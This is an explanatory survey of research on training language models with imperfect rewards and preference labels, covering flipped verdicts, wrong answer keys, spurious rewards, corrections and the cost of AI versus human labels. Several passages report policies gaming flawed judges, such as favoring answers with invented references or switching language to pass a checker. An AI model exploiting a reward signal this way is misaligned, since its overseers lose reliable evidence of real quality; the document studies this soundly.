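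Clustered errors aren't always worse than scattered ones. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, consider a judge that occasionally reverses every verdict in a group. If this happens with probability e, the average advantage is 1 − 2e times the clean one, as with preference labels, because each reversal flips the sign of every advantage in the group. A group of eight bad answers is unaffected, because its eight identical rewards remain identical. If the judge instead flips each verdict independently 10 percent of the time, 57 percent of such groups contain at least one mistaken pass, and GRPO then reinforces a bad answer at random. These updates cancel on average, but they make training less steady. Two judges with the same error rates can therefore give training signals of different quality.

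Errors that depend on a feature of the answer are the most serious problem for the theory, because the policy can change how often it produces that feature. Rule-based checkers often reject correct answers written in an unexpected format. This problem is usually temporary because the policy can learn to use the accepted format, which raises the true positive rate. Language-model judges more often accept bad answers that have some superficial feature. Gupta and Joshi cite tests in which a single symbol or a generic opening phrase led Llama 3 70B to accept worthless answers about 81 percent of the time.

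Judge B from the earlier example shows how this can lower J. In the version where the only bad answers it passes are those with invented references, J starts at 0.8. These answers always pass, but only 90 percent of good answers do. In the long run, GRPO therefore favors these answers over good ones, while the other bad answers disappear. Once every remaining bad answer contains invented references, the false positive rate is 1 and J is −0.1.

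*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) confirmed in controlled experiments that a judge with a very low initial false positive rate can still ruin a policy. The starting value of J is therefore not enough to predict the outcome when errors depend on the answer. Gupta and Joshi found no theory for such errors equivalent to the one Rad and colleagues developed for random errors, so the break-even point in that case has no known formula.

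## What happened when models were trained on deliberately wrong rewards?

In some experiments, a model learned almost as well with a fifth of its rewards wrong as with fully correct rewards, because the errors were random and changed each time a question came up. Errors that recur whenever a question comes up do more harm, because further training repeats them instead of averaging them out. In these experiments, a reward counts as wrong if it contradicts a unit test or a correct answer key, not a human rating.

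### Reversed rewards on Python problems

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems. Each problem has three unit tests, and a program's reward is the share of tests it passes. Each time a problem came up, the model wrote 16 programs, and with a chosen probability the researchers reversed every test result for all 16. They then tested the model's programs for 90 other problems without reversing any results.

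Before training, the model scored 0.487. The table gives the average of two evaluations late in training.

| Groups reversed | Runs | Score | Difference from clean rewards (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0.890 | | |
| 5% | 3 | 0.882 | −0.8 | −4.3 to +2.7 |
| 10% | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 15% | 4 | 0.885 | −0.5 | −2.7 to +1.7 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
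| 25% | 4 | 0.876 | −1.4 | −3.5 to +0.8 |
| 30% | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50% | 4 | 0.355 | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

The average loss stays below 1 point through 20 percent and reaches 2 points at 30 percent, but the intervals include larger losses. At 20 percent, the true loss could be almost 3 points. The intervals cover only variation between training runs, not the choice of the 90 problems, so the real uncertainty is larger.

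The loss may grow so suddenly after 30 percent because many more problems then have reversed rewards most of the times they appear. Each problem came up about 33 times during training. If 30 percent of groups are reversed, fewer than 1 percent of problems have mostly reversed rewards, compared with about 12 percent of problems if 40 percent of groups are reversed. This estimate ignores what the policy carries over from one problem to another, but it fits the pattern in the table.

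At a 50 percent error rate in the rewards, Youden's J is zero, which in theory is the break-even point. The four runs differed so much that the interval for their results includes impossible values. Their best scores during training averaged 0.599, still above the starting score. This may be partly because the researchers left the penalty for answers without a code block unchanged, so the policy could still learn to put its code in one.

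The 40 percent runs lost more reliability than ability. At their best, they solved 75.6 percent of problems on the first attempt, compared with 81.4 percent for clean training, but both solved 89.4 percent at least once in 16 attempts. A small check on graduate-level science questions also showed little harm. The model scored 0.540 before training, 0.600 after clean training and 0.603 after training with 30 percent of groups reversed, although each figure comes from a single run.

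Random errors hurt performance more in other setups. El Mansouri and colleagues flipped each answer's reward independently. With a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.2, Qwen3-0.6B fell from 74.3 to 69.4 percent on grade-school mathematics. With rates of 0.3 and 0.4 on harder problems, Qwen3-4B lost 27 points, while Llama-3.2-3B lost only 0.2 points.

Part of the difference from the Python results may be due to the training method. El Mansouri and colleagues used a KL penalty, while Plesner and colleagues did not and also left out clipping, which limits how much an update can gain from changing a word's probability. Gupta and Joshi report that restoring clipping in a short test raised the score with noisy rewards by about 6 points. More computation doesn't necessarily help. In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, two small Qwen2.5 models trained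 on noisy rewards still trailed their counterparts trained on clean rewards, even with many more answers per prompt.

### Four patterns of error at the same rate

Plesner and colleagues also compared four ways to make 10 percent of the test results wrong. All four have false positive and false negative rates of 0.1, so J is always 0.8. The table gives the scores at the last evaluation.

| What the researchers reversed at random | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
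|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All results for a whole group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test's results for a whole group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All results for a single program | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| One test's result for a single program | 0.852 | 0.864 |

For both models, errors shared by the whole group did less harm than errors that affected individual programs separately. Most of these figures come from one or two runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

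A likely reason is that errors shared by the whole group don't create differences between equal rewards. Suppose all 16 programs pass all three tests, which happens more often once the policy is good. Reversing programs separately creates a false difference in rewards in 81 percent of such groups, and reversing single results does so in 99 percent.

Reversing one test for the whole group is also mild because a program that passes all three tests still outscores one that fails all three, by two thirds to one third. Their order changes only if at least two tests are reversed, which happens in 2.8 percent of groups.

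Even errors that affect a whole group can differ at the same error rates. In the main experiment, a single random decision reverses everything. In a second version, one decision turns all passes into fails and a separate decision turns all fails into passes. If each happens 10 percent of the time, the error rates are the same as before, but the effect on the group changes:

| Effect on the group's advantages | One decision | Two decisions |
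|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90% | 81% |
| Reversed | 10% | 1% |
| Erased, because all rewards are equal | 0% | 18% |

The average advantage is 0.8 times the clean advantage in both versions, but its variance is half as large with two decisions. Plesner and colleagues tested 25 combinations of false positive and false negative rates with the second version. These runs can't show which kind of error is worse, because swapping the two rates leaves the percentages in the table unchanged.

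### Two model judges in place of the tests

The researchers then replaced the unit tests with a language model that read each program and predicted whether it would pass each test, so the errors were realistic rather than random. With Qwen3 30B-A3B as the judge, the policy's best score was 0.871, compared with 0.900 for clean rewards. With the smaller Qwen3 4B, it was 0.704, well below the 0.817 that the policy reached with 40 percent of groups reversed.

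The validation score of the policy trained with the smaller judge peaked at step 39 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's rewards kept rising. This looks like over-optimization, although the rewards come from the training problems and the scores from the validation problems.

Both judges had a true positive rate above 90 percent when measured against the real tests, so that rate alone would not have revealed the problem. The smaller judge had lower precision, but precision depends on the share of good answers, and each judge graded a different policy. With one run per judge, the experiment can't show which property of the smaller judge caused the problem. A later study by Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues compares real judges more systematically.

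### Gains from random rewards

An earlier experiment seemed to show that rewards hardly need to be correct. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. They measured the improvement on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
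|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the policy gave most often | 27.1 |
| An answer labeled as incorrect | 24.1 |
| Pure chance | 21.4 |
| The required answer format | 13.8 |

A reward given by chance has a J of zero, so in theory it should produce no systematic improvement. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which limits how much an update raises a word's probability. If the limit is 20 percent above the previous probability, a word at 10 percent stops gaining from the update at 12 percent. A word at 90 percent would have a limit of 108 percent, which it can't reach, so clipping never holds it back. Over many random updates, this favors what the model already does often. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code that it doesn't run, and the share of such answers rose from 65 to more than 90 percent. The same training often failed to help other model families,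 such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) disputes this explanation and argues that the model had seen the test problems before. Its evidence, as reported by Gupta and Joshi, is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of a MATH-500 problem from the first 60 percent in 54.6 percent of cases, while Llama 3.1 8B could do so in only 3.8 percent. On a benchmark the model had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this account by identifying network layers through which training on wrong rewards brings out memorized answers.

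*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues instead that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the policy's answers are. Its experiments used training data that it describes as free of contamination. Gupta and Joshi list the strength of the starting model as a third possible cause and regard the question as open.

The starting scores are also in doubt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the accuracy reported in several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized evaluations and found discrepancies. If a model starts with a low score because it presents its answers badly, training that fixes the presentation will raise the score even if the model gets no better at mathematics. This is plausible because rewarding the format alone produced a gain of 13.8 points.

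Under each of these explanations, the model learned no mathematics from the random rewards. A higher score for a Qwen model on an old benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a judge is useful. Comparing the judge-trained model with one trained on random rewards and another rewarded only for format would show how much of the gain comes from the judge.

### Wrong answers that were right

A simpler explanation for part of the 24.1-point gain from incorrect answers is that many of those answers were correct. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked the answers that Shao and colleagues had used and found that eight in a first sample of 20 were right. Some problems have several valid answers but only one in the key, and the checking program sometimes failed to recognize the same answer in another form.

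Zhu and Kang then used GPT-5 Pro to list all valid answers to each problem. A checking program and GPT-5 compared the supposedly wrong answers with these lists. This removed 16.4 percent of the data and left 12,769 problems. The researchers examined a final sample of 100 by hand and found no errors by the GPT-5 judge, so its error rate is probably below 3 percent.

They trained the same model on the remaining wrong answers. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than when trained on correct answers, and 10.0 and 8.5 points lower on the competition problem sets AIME and AMC. It did no better than a model rewarded only for answer format. It solved slightly more problems than the untrained model when each had one attempt, but fewer when each had several.

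The loss grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points when 10 percent were wrong to 9.8 points when all were wrong. "Destructive" is a strong word for the smallest of these losses, which are similar to the small losses on the Python problems.

Zhu and Kang found larger drops in accuracy when people had made the mistakes. They used BIRD, a dataset of questions about databases, each with a query that should retrieve the answer, and found that 372 of 600 examples (62 percent) needed correction. They trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters on each version of the data, original and corrected, then tested them on a separate set that others had corrected. Accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original data than on the corrected data.

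### Errors that change and errors that stay

A wrong answer key does not reverse the rewards, which helps reconcile these findings. Suppose the policy answers the earlier question, "What is 17 times 24?", four times, with 408, 408, 398 and 418. The correct answer is 408.

| Source of the rewards | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Correct key (408) | 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| Correct key, rewards reversed | 0, 0, 1, 1 | −1, −1, +1, +1 |
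| Wrong key (398) | 0, 0, 1, 0 | −0.58, −0.58, +1.73, −0.58 |
| Wrong key (512) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

A wrong key rewards one particular mistake, so it has no effect if the policy never makes that mistake. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) calls such keys inactive, and calls a wrong key active if the policy can produce its answer. The same 50 percent error rate therefore has different effects in the two experiments. Reversing half of the groups leaves no useful signal on average, while giving half of the questions wrong keys still leaves correct rewards for the other half. With 50 percent wrong keys, Zhu and Kang's policies ended only 3.1 to 7.3 points below clean training.

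Zhu and Kang deliberately used active wrong keys in their mathematics experiment, taking them from the untrained model's own answers. During training, the model earned 149 percent more reward on these keys than on correct ones, so its old mistakes were easier to reproduce than the right answers. They call this a confirmation bias loop, in which training makes the model more certain of errors it already tended to make.

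Their test with random numbers as keys fits this account less well. Most of those keys should have been inactive, yet accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model. This may be because GRPO gives a very large advantage to a single pass among 16 answers, so a few chance matches could have had a large effect.

The experiments also differ in whether the same errors repeated. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors on each pass, so a problem with reversed rewards on one pass usually had correct rewards on the next. If they had drawn the errors once, at a rate of 20 percent, about 75 of the 374 problems would have had reversed rewards on all 33 passes. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, a wrong key stayed the same on all three passes. The policy trained with wrong keys peaked near step 200 and then got worse, while the one trained with correct keys improved until about step 600.

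Errors that stay the same throughout training don't always do much harm, because a model can apply what it learns from correctly labeled questions to the mislabeled ones. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer. In most settings, models trained with up to 30 percent of the answers wrong performed about as well as those trained only on correct answers. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70 percent wrong. Llama was less robust and learned the wrong answers almost as fast as the correct ones.

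Some consistent errors disappear during training. Egashira and colleagues used a checker that rejected correct arithmetic answers if they contained a common formatting mark. The policy stopped using the mark and eventually did about as well as one trained with an error-free checker. When the checker rejected correct answers in English, the policy learned to answer in Chinese.

It is therefore plausible that changing errors average out while models learn fixed ones, but the evidence comes from comparing different tasks and models. None of these studies trained the same policy with the same errors in both changing and fixed form. Gupta and Joshi emphasize another difference between the two groups of studies: the errors are random in one and follow the model's own mistakes in the other. The database results suggest that fixed errors can be harmful even when people made them, although 62 percent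 is a very high share.

### Correcting the rewards

A developer who knows how often a judge errs can use a formula to compensate for the errors on average. El Mansouri and colleagues start from the correction described earlier, which subtracts the false positive rate from each reward and divides the result by J. To keep GRPO from canceling the correction, they divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that correct rewards would have had. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by a standard deviation, so the correction multiplies every advantage by 1 ÷ J, which doubles the advantages when J is 0.5.

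In both cases, the correction changes the size of the update for a group but not which answers it favors. A bad answer that the judge passes still gets a positive advantage. Larger updates can still help, because noise weakens the effect of the rewards relative to the KL penalty, but a higher learning rate or a weaker penalty might help about as much. In one test, a corrected Llama model trained on noisy rewards reached 71.0 percent, compared with 65.7 percent for an uncorrected model trained on clean rewards. This suggests that larger updates helped the model regardless of the noise.

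The method needs both of the judge's error rates. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated them on 20 percent of the training data, using 747 correct solutions and 747 that they had made wrong by altering numbers. A policy's real mistakes may be harder or easier to detect than altered numbers, so the estimates could be inaccurate. With real reward models as judges, the correction raised mathematics accuracy by 2.3 to 6.7 points under Dr. GRPO, and programming accuracy by 0.1 to 1.5 points.

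One of their comparisons suggests that chance could explain some of these gains. They tested GRPO with the corrected reward but the usual division, which in theory leaves every advantage unchanged. Accuracy should have stayed about the same, but with one reward model it fell from 76.5 to 72.8 percent. This 3.7-point drop is larger than the 2.7-point gain from the full correction in the same setting.

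*Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two corrections. The backward correction also requires both error rates, and it becomes unstable when J is small. The forward correction requires only the false negative rate. A developer can estimate this rate during training by having a small model recheck about 10 percent of the answers that a rule-based checker rejects. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the checker rejected good answers because of their format. With real checkers, the gains were 1.2 to 2.8 points.

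Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on fixed wrong keys and found no consistent improvement, even though they gave it the true noise rate, which a developer would not normally know. When 50 percent of the keys were wrong, neither this correction nor any of four other modified training methods gained more than 2 points over ordinary GRPO on every benchmark. On the database questions, models trained with the forward correction scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below those trained on corrected data.

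The correction fails here because an average error rate doesn't show which keys are wrong. If half the keys are wrong, the checker's false negative rate is about 50 percent overall, but close to 0 on some questions and 100 percent on the others. The formula treats two groups with the same passes and fails alike, even if the key is right for one and wrong for the other. The method of El Mansouri and colleagues, which Zhu and Kang did not test, has the same limitation because it uses a single pair of error rates for all questions.

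Errors that stay fixed during training therefore have to be corrected in the labels themselves. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* does this automatically by replacing suspect labels with the policy's most frequent answer, which works only if that answer is usually right. For the 600 database examples, Zhu and Kang had one researcher propose each correction, a second check it, and a third help settle disagreements.

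## When do AI preference labels stop helping, and what do human labels add?

AI preference labels with random errors can improve a policy until nearly half of the labels are wrong. Human labels help most when an AI labeler keeps making the same mistake, because collecting more AI labels only repeats it. In most of the experiments behind these findings, a label counts as wrong if it contradicts a reward model or a dataset's original label. People compared the finished policies in only a few of the experiments.

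### Policies trained on flipped labels

In 2024, Gao and colleagues measured how a policy's quality falls as its labels get worse. They trained a reward model with 11 billion parameters to serve as the reference judge, using human preferences for summarizing Reddit posts and for giving helpful answers in a dialogue. The policy was T5-Large, which has 770 million parameters. It wrote eight answers to each prompt, which the researchers grouped into four pairs. The reference judge labeled the pairs, the researchers flipped a chosen share of the labels, and the policy trained on them with DPO. The reference judge then compared the trained policy's answers with the starting model's.

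Three kinds of noise introduced errors into the labels. Random noise flips each label with the same probability. Stochastic noise flips a label more often when the two answers have similar scores, as a hesitant person might. Gaussian noise adds a random error to each answer's score before the comparison, which imitates an inaccurate reward model.

With 45 percent of the labels wrong, the policy still beat the starting model in more than half of the comparisons, but with 50 percent wrong, it lost more often than it won. Below a noise rate of 30 percent, adding ten points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40 percent, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The three kinds of noise were about equally harmful.

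The steepening fits the theory, in which the strength of the signal is 1 − 2e. A rise in noise from 10 to 20 percent removes a quarter of the signal, while a rise from 40 to 50 percent removes all that is left. The theory predicts that the policy stops improving at 50 percent, but not that it gets worse. It probably gets worse because random labels still change the policy, and most random changes to a trained model are harmful.

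A stronger KL penalty did not reduce the damage. Removing the labels with the least confident preferences did, for some kinds of noise.

### Newer tests

In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model about twice the size of T5-Large, on 19,852 comparisons with up to 30 percent of the labels flipped at random. The table gives win rates against a policy trained with plain DPO on the unflipped labels, so 50 means no loss. An 8-billion-parameter reward model judged the answers.

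| Labels flipped | Plain DPO | DPO corrected for the noise rate | PLC-DPO | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0 | | 53.8 | 52.8 |
| 10% | 45.9 | 49.4 | 53.7 | 53.4 |
| 20% | 41.7 | 46.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| 30% | 34.5 | 40.0 | 54.0 | 55.1 |

The figures for plain DPO look worse than those Gao and colleagues reported in 2024, but they come from a stricter comparison. They compare each policy with its cleanly trained counterpart, while Gao and colleagues compared each policy with the starting model. A policy that loses to its cleanly trained counterpart two times out of three may still be much better than the model it started from.

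The corrected version is the one that Chowdhury and colleagues analyzed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its loss, the quantity that training reduces:

corrected loss = ((1 − e) × loss with the label as given − e × loss with the label reversed) ÷ (1 − 2e)

This correction cancels the effect of the flipped labels on average, but it doesn't identify which labels are wrong. When the researchers gave it the true noise rate, it recovered about 85 percent of the loss in win rate at 10 percent noise but only 35 percent at 30 percent noise. This is roughly as expected, because the theory calls for 6.25 times as many labels at 30 percent noise and the policy was given no additional labels.

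RW-DPO and PLC-DPO treat each label separately. RW-DPO gives every label full weight at first, then lowers a label's weight when the policy strongly prefers the other response. Both methods beat plain DPO on unflipped labels at every noise rate, and also when no labels had been flipped. Finding the flipped labels probably doesn't explain these gains. RW-DPO flagged only about 30 percent of the flipped labels, along with 11 to 13 percent of the others, and PLC-DPO did just as well while spreading its corrections evenly over flipped and unflipped labels. Both methods may work mainly by keeping the policy from fitting every label too closely.

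Reward models also tolerate a lot of random label noise. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that their accuracy hardly changed until 30 to 40 percent of the labels were flipped. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced labels with random ones instead of flipping them. An 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 0.804 on RewardBench with 25 percent random labels, 0.757 with 50 percent and 0.532 with 100 percent. A random label is correct about half the time, so making 50 percent of the labels random is equivalent to flipping only about 25 percent.

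One experiment found a break-even point close to the theoretical one. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) trained a model to recognize whether two texts express the same preference, using 750 examples, and swapped the right and wrong answers in some of them. The model's accuracy was 65.2 percent before training and 68.6 percent after training on correct examples. With half of the examples swapped it was 65.6 percent, and with 70 percent swapped it was 63.3 percent. On a harder test, however, 30 percent noise erased half of the gain, so noise well below the break-even point can still remove much of the benefit of training.

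### Wrong labels on close pairs

A reward model's accuracy can understate the effect of wrong labels. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on dialogues with randomly flipped labels. Flipping 10 percent of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points but changed which answer it preferred in 11 percent of pairs. Accuracy fell so little because some of these changes corrected wrong preferences.

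Wu also used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the choices with the reward model trained on unflipped labels. The model trained with half of its labels flipped chose answers that were no better than randomly picked ones. Its own scores for the chosen answers still rose as it had more to choose from, but this would happen with any judge, because adding answers cannot lower the highest score. Its scores also had a correlation of 0.39 with answer length, compared with 0.16 for the model trained on unflipped labels, so a policy trained on them might learn to write longer answers.

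The effect of wrong labels also depends on which pairs are mislabeled. When Wu flipped the labels on the 30 percent of pairs with the clearest preferences, the smaller reward model's preference changed in 23 percent of pairs. When Wu flipped the 30 percent with the closest preferences, it changed in 40 percent, almost as many as when Wu flipped half of all labels at random.

This is compatible with the finding that all three kinds of noise do similar harm, even though two of them mostly affect close pairs. Those two never make a label wrong more than half the time, even when the answers are nearly equal, so the policy learns little from close pairs. Wu reversed the label on every close pair, which trained the reward model to prefer the worse answer. A judge biased toward long answers could have a similar effect if it picks the longer one whenever two answers are about equally good.

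### AI labels compared with human labels

In the best-known direct comparison, *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) trained one policy with human preference labels and another with labels from PaLM 2 Large, a Google model. They trained a reward model on each set of labels, then used it to score the outputs of a PaLM 2 policy much smaller than PaLM 2 Large during reinforcement learning.

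They measured the quality of the AI labels as "labeler alignment", the share of pairs in which the AI model and the human rater preferred the same answer. To reduce the effect of answer order, they showed the model each pair in both orders and averaged the results. The AI labels contradicted the human ones in 22 percent of the summary pairs on which the human rater was very confident, and in about 28 to 30 percent of the dialogue pairs (see the earlier table of disagreement rates).

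People then judged the finished policies:

| Human verdict | Trained on AI labels | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summary preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful answer preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| Answer rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

In direct comparisons, people preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the one trained on human labels 50 percent of the time for summaries and 52 percent for helpful answers, so neither was clearly better. Lee and colleagues also found that training on both kinds of label together was no better than training on human labels alone. They estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

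Labels that contradict people in up to 30 percent of pairs can train an equally good policy because people make mistakes too. If human labels are wrong with probability h, AI labels are wrong with probability a, and their errors are unrelated, then:

disagreement = a + h − 2 × a × h

If 20 percent of the human labels are wrong and the AI labels disagree with them 30 percent of the time, only about 17 percent of the AI labels are wrong, which would make them slightly better than the human ones. Comparing the final policies is therefore more informative than measuring labeler alignment, although the comparison covers just one family of models and three tasks.

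The way a developer asks for the labels also makes a large difference. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) measured how often Llama 3.1 405B agreed with human preferences when it chose between two answers and when it scored each answer separately:

| Task | Choosing between two answers | Scoring each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 73% | 79% |
| Helpfulness | 68% | 74% |
| Harmlessness | 60% | 82% |

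On harmlessness, the same model looks barely better than guessing with one method but as reliable as many human raters with the other. Lee and colleagues also got good results from scoring answers separately. In one version, a small PaLM 2 model rated every answer from 1 to 10 during training, and those ratings served directly as the reward, without a separate reward model. People preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 74 percent of the time.

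### Sending people the likely mistakes

If an AI model labels most pairs correctly, paying people to label all of them is wasteful. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, have people label only the pairs that the AI model has probably got wrong. Their method works as follows:

1. A general-purpose model, such as GPT-4o, labels every pair according to written criteria.
2. A reward model trains on these labels.
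3. The reward model scores both answers in each pair, and the researchers rank the pairs by how strongly its scores support the AI label. A label that fits the general pattern ends up near the top. One that conflicts with it ends up near the bottom, and is more likely to be wrong.
4. The method reverses the labels at the very bottom automatically. People label the pairs just above them, where the reward model is less certain.
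5. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels near the top. The doubtful labels in between are left out.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat, and the last reward model labels the whole dataset for DPO.

Each round uses human labels for about 1 percent of the full dataset. After people labeled 6 percent of the dialogue data, or roughly 9,700 pairs, the reward model's accuracy was 89.6 percent, compared with 74.7 percent for GPT-4o. For summaries, human labels for 7 percent of the data raised accuracy from 78.8 to 88.0 percent.

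Policies trained on the resulting labels also did well. The table gives their win rates against the starting model:

| Labels used for DPO | Dialogues | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for randomly chosen pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| *RLTHF*, with 6 to 7% human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Results were better with 6 to 7 percent of the human labels than with all of them, but the judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not people. With about 4,000 test prompts per task, the lead over full human labeling is around two standard errors, not counting variation between training runs.

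A more serious problem is that the experiment collected no new human labels. Xu and colleagues took human labels from existing datasets, trained a reward model on all of them, and then reversed the 25 percent of dialogue labels and 20 percent of summary labels that contradicted its scores. They treated the resulting labels as correct. This makes the task easier in two ways. Another reward model can probably predict these labels more easily than it can predict real people's choices. The altered labels also contain information from the full set of human labels, which a developer who pays for only 6 percent would not have.

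The reversal seemed to improve the labels. Training on the reversed labels gave a win rate of 55.7 percent for dialogues, compared with 51.0 percent for the originals. But the 6 to 7 percent figure applies to unusually consistent annotators, and real annotators would probably have to label more.

The experiment gives better evidence that both which pairs are chosen and how they are used in training matter. In a test with a weaker initial labeler, five rounds without human labels left accuracy on dialogues at about 75 percent. Adding human labels without repeating them or removing doubtful AI labels gave 75.8 percent, while the full method reached 87.7 percent. A few thousand human labels can easily have little effect when mixed with tens of thousands of AI labels.

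### Other ways to divide the work

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) also uses a reward model's mistakes to direct the labeling, but people label the examples that reveal the mistakes instead of correcting them one by one. Annotators first label a small set of pairs under strict rules. They may use search engines and language models but must make the final decision themselves. For every pair in this set that the reward model gets wrong, a program retrieves up to eight similar pairs from a large pool of public preference data with unverified labels. It retrieves fewer for pairs the model gets right with less than full confidence. Several language models then relabel the retrieved pairs, with similar pairs from the annotators' set in the prompt as examples.

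After eight rounds and about a million pairs, the process continues without people. The final training set had 26 million pairs. The resulting 8-billion-parameter reward model beat all earlier open reward models on seven benchmarks, and the same model judged the policies of Luo and colleagues. Tests with parts of the method removed showed that the human labels and the strict rules both helped. Because each human label can influence many AI labels, a human mistake can also spread to many of them.

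People have judged the results of at least one method of this kind. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) labels pairs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. In a small human evaluation on dialogues, a policy trained on the probe's labels won 76.2 percent of comparisons with one trained on 50,000 original labels. The training method was IPO, a relative of DPO. The result supports the idea that cleaned-up labels can work better than the human labels they derive from, though the sample was too small to say by how much.

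Targeting human labels at particular questions isn't always better than dividing them evenly. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) studies how to divide a budget for human labels among survey-style questions to get an accurate estimate, not to improve a policy. When the harder questions were also less important and more expensive to label, an even split came within about 1 percent of the best possible result. With a budget of 1,000 labels, a method that learned how to divide them as it went had 7.2 percent more error than an even split. A developer with few human labels may therefore do better with a simple rule, such as an even split.

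### What a label is worth

The theory gives a way to compare prices. The number of labels needed grows in proportion to 1 ÷ (1 − 2e)². Suppose AI labels are wrong 30 percent of the time and human labels 20 percent. Then 10,000 perfect labels are worth about 62,500 AI labels or 27,800 human ones. The ratio is:

(1 − 2 × 0.2)² ÷ (1 − 2 × 0.3)² = 0.36 ÷ 0.16 = 2.25

AI labels are better value only if each costs less than about 44 percent (1 ÷ 2.25) of the price of a human label. The table repeats the calculation for other AI error rates, keeping the human error rate at 20 percent.

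| AI labels wrong | AI labels equal to one human label | AI labels win below this share of the human price |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.44 | 69% |
| 30% | 2.25 | 44% |
| 35% | 4 | 25% |
| 40% | 9 | 11% |
| 45% | 36 | 3% |

At Lambert's prices of a dollar per human label and a cent per AI label, the human labels in the example cost $27,800 and the AI labels cost $625. AI labels would remain cheaper for the same benefit until about 47 percent of them were wrong. If 30 percent are wrong, AI labels are still cheaper after including the extra answers and training they require, unless those cost more than about 78 cents per extra pair.

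The human error rate in this example may be too low. Wu had 50 people compare pairs from a public dialogue dataset, and they agreed with the existing human labels only 56 percent of the time. If both sets of labels were equally good and their errors unrelated, about a third of each would be wrong. AI labels with a 30 percent error rate would then be better than human labels even at the same price. But some of the disagreement may reflect legitimate differences of opinion, which this calculation counts as errors.

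Asking people to explain their choices does not reliably catch mistakes. After some comparisons, Wu secretly swapped the answers and asked participants to justify choosing the one they had rejected. Participants noticed the swap in only 9 percent of 200 cases. A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence for a label, although this result doesn't show that the original choices were wrong.

### Why shared biases break the calculation

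The price comparison assumes that each label's error is independent of the others and of what the answers look like. Suppose the AI labeler is biased toward long answers. In 60 percent of pairs the longer answer is better, and the AI labeler is always right. In the other 40 percent the shorter answer is better, but the AI labeler picks the longer one three times out of four. The overall error rate is still 30 percent.

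If the errors were random, 6.25 times as many labels would make up for them. Extra labels don't help here because most labels are wrong when the shorter answer is better, so the policy learns to write long answers even in those cases.

Adding a few human labels may not be enough. If people who make no mistakes supply 20 percent of the labels in the example, 60 percent of the labels on pairs where the shorter answer is better are still wrong. People would have to supply more than a third of all labels for most of the labels on those pairs to be correct.

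Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, use the human labels to measure the bias instead. For pairs that have both kinds of label, they calculate how much the AI labels change the DPO loss, and subtract this difference:

corrected loss = loss on AI-labeled pairs − (loss with AI labels − loss with human labels, on pairs that have both)

This is the same idea as prediction-powered inference, which corrects a judge's average score. The method also gives some pairs more weight because the human-labeled answers may come from a different model.

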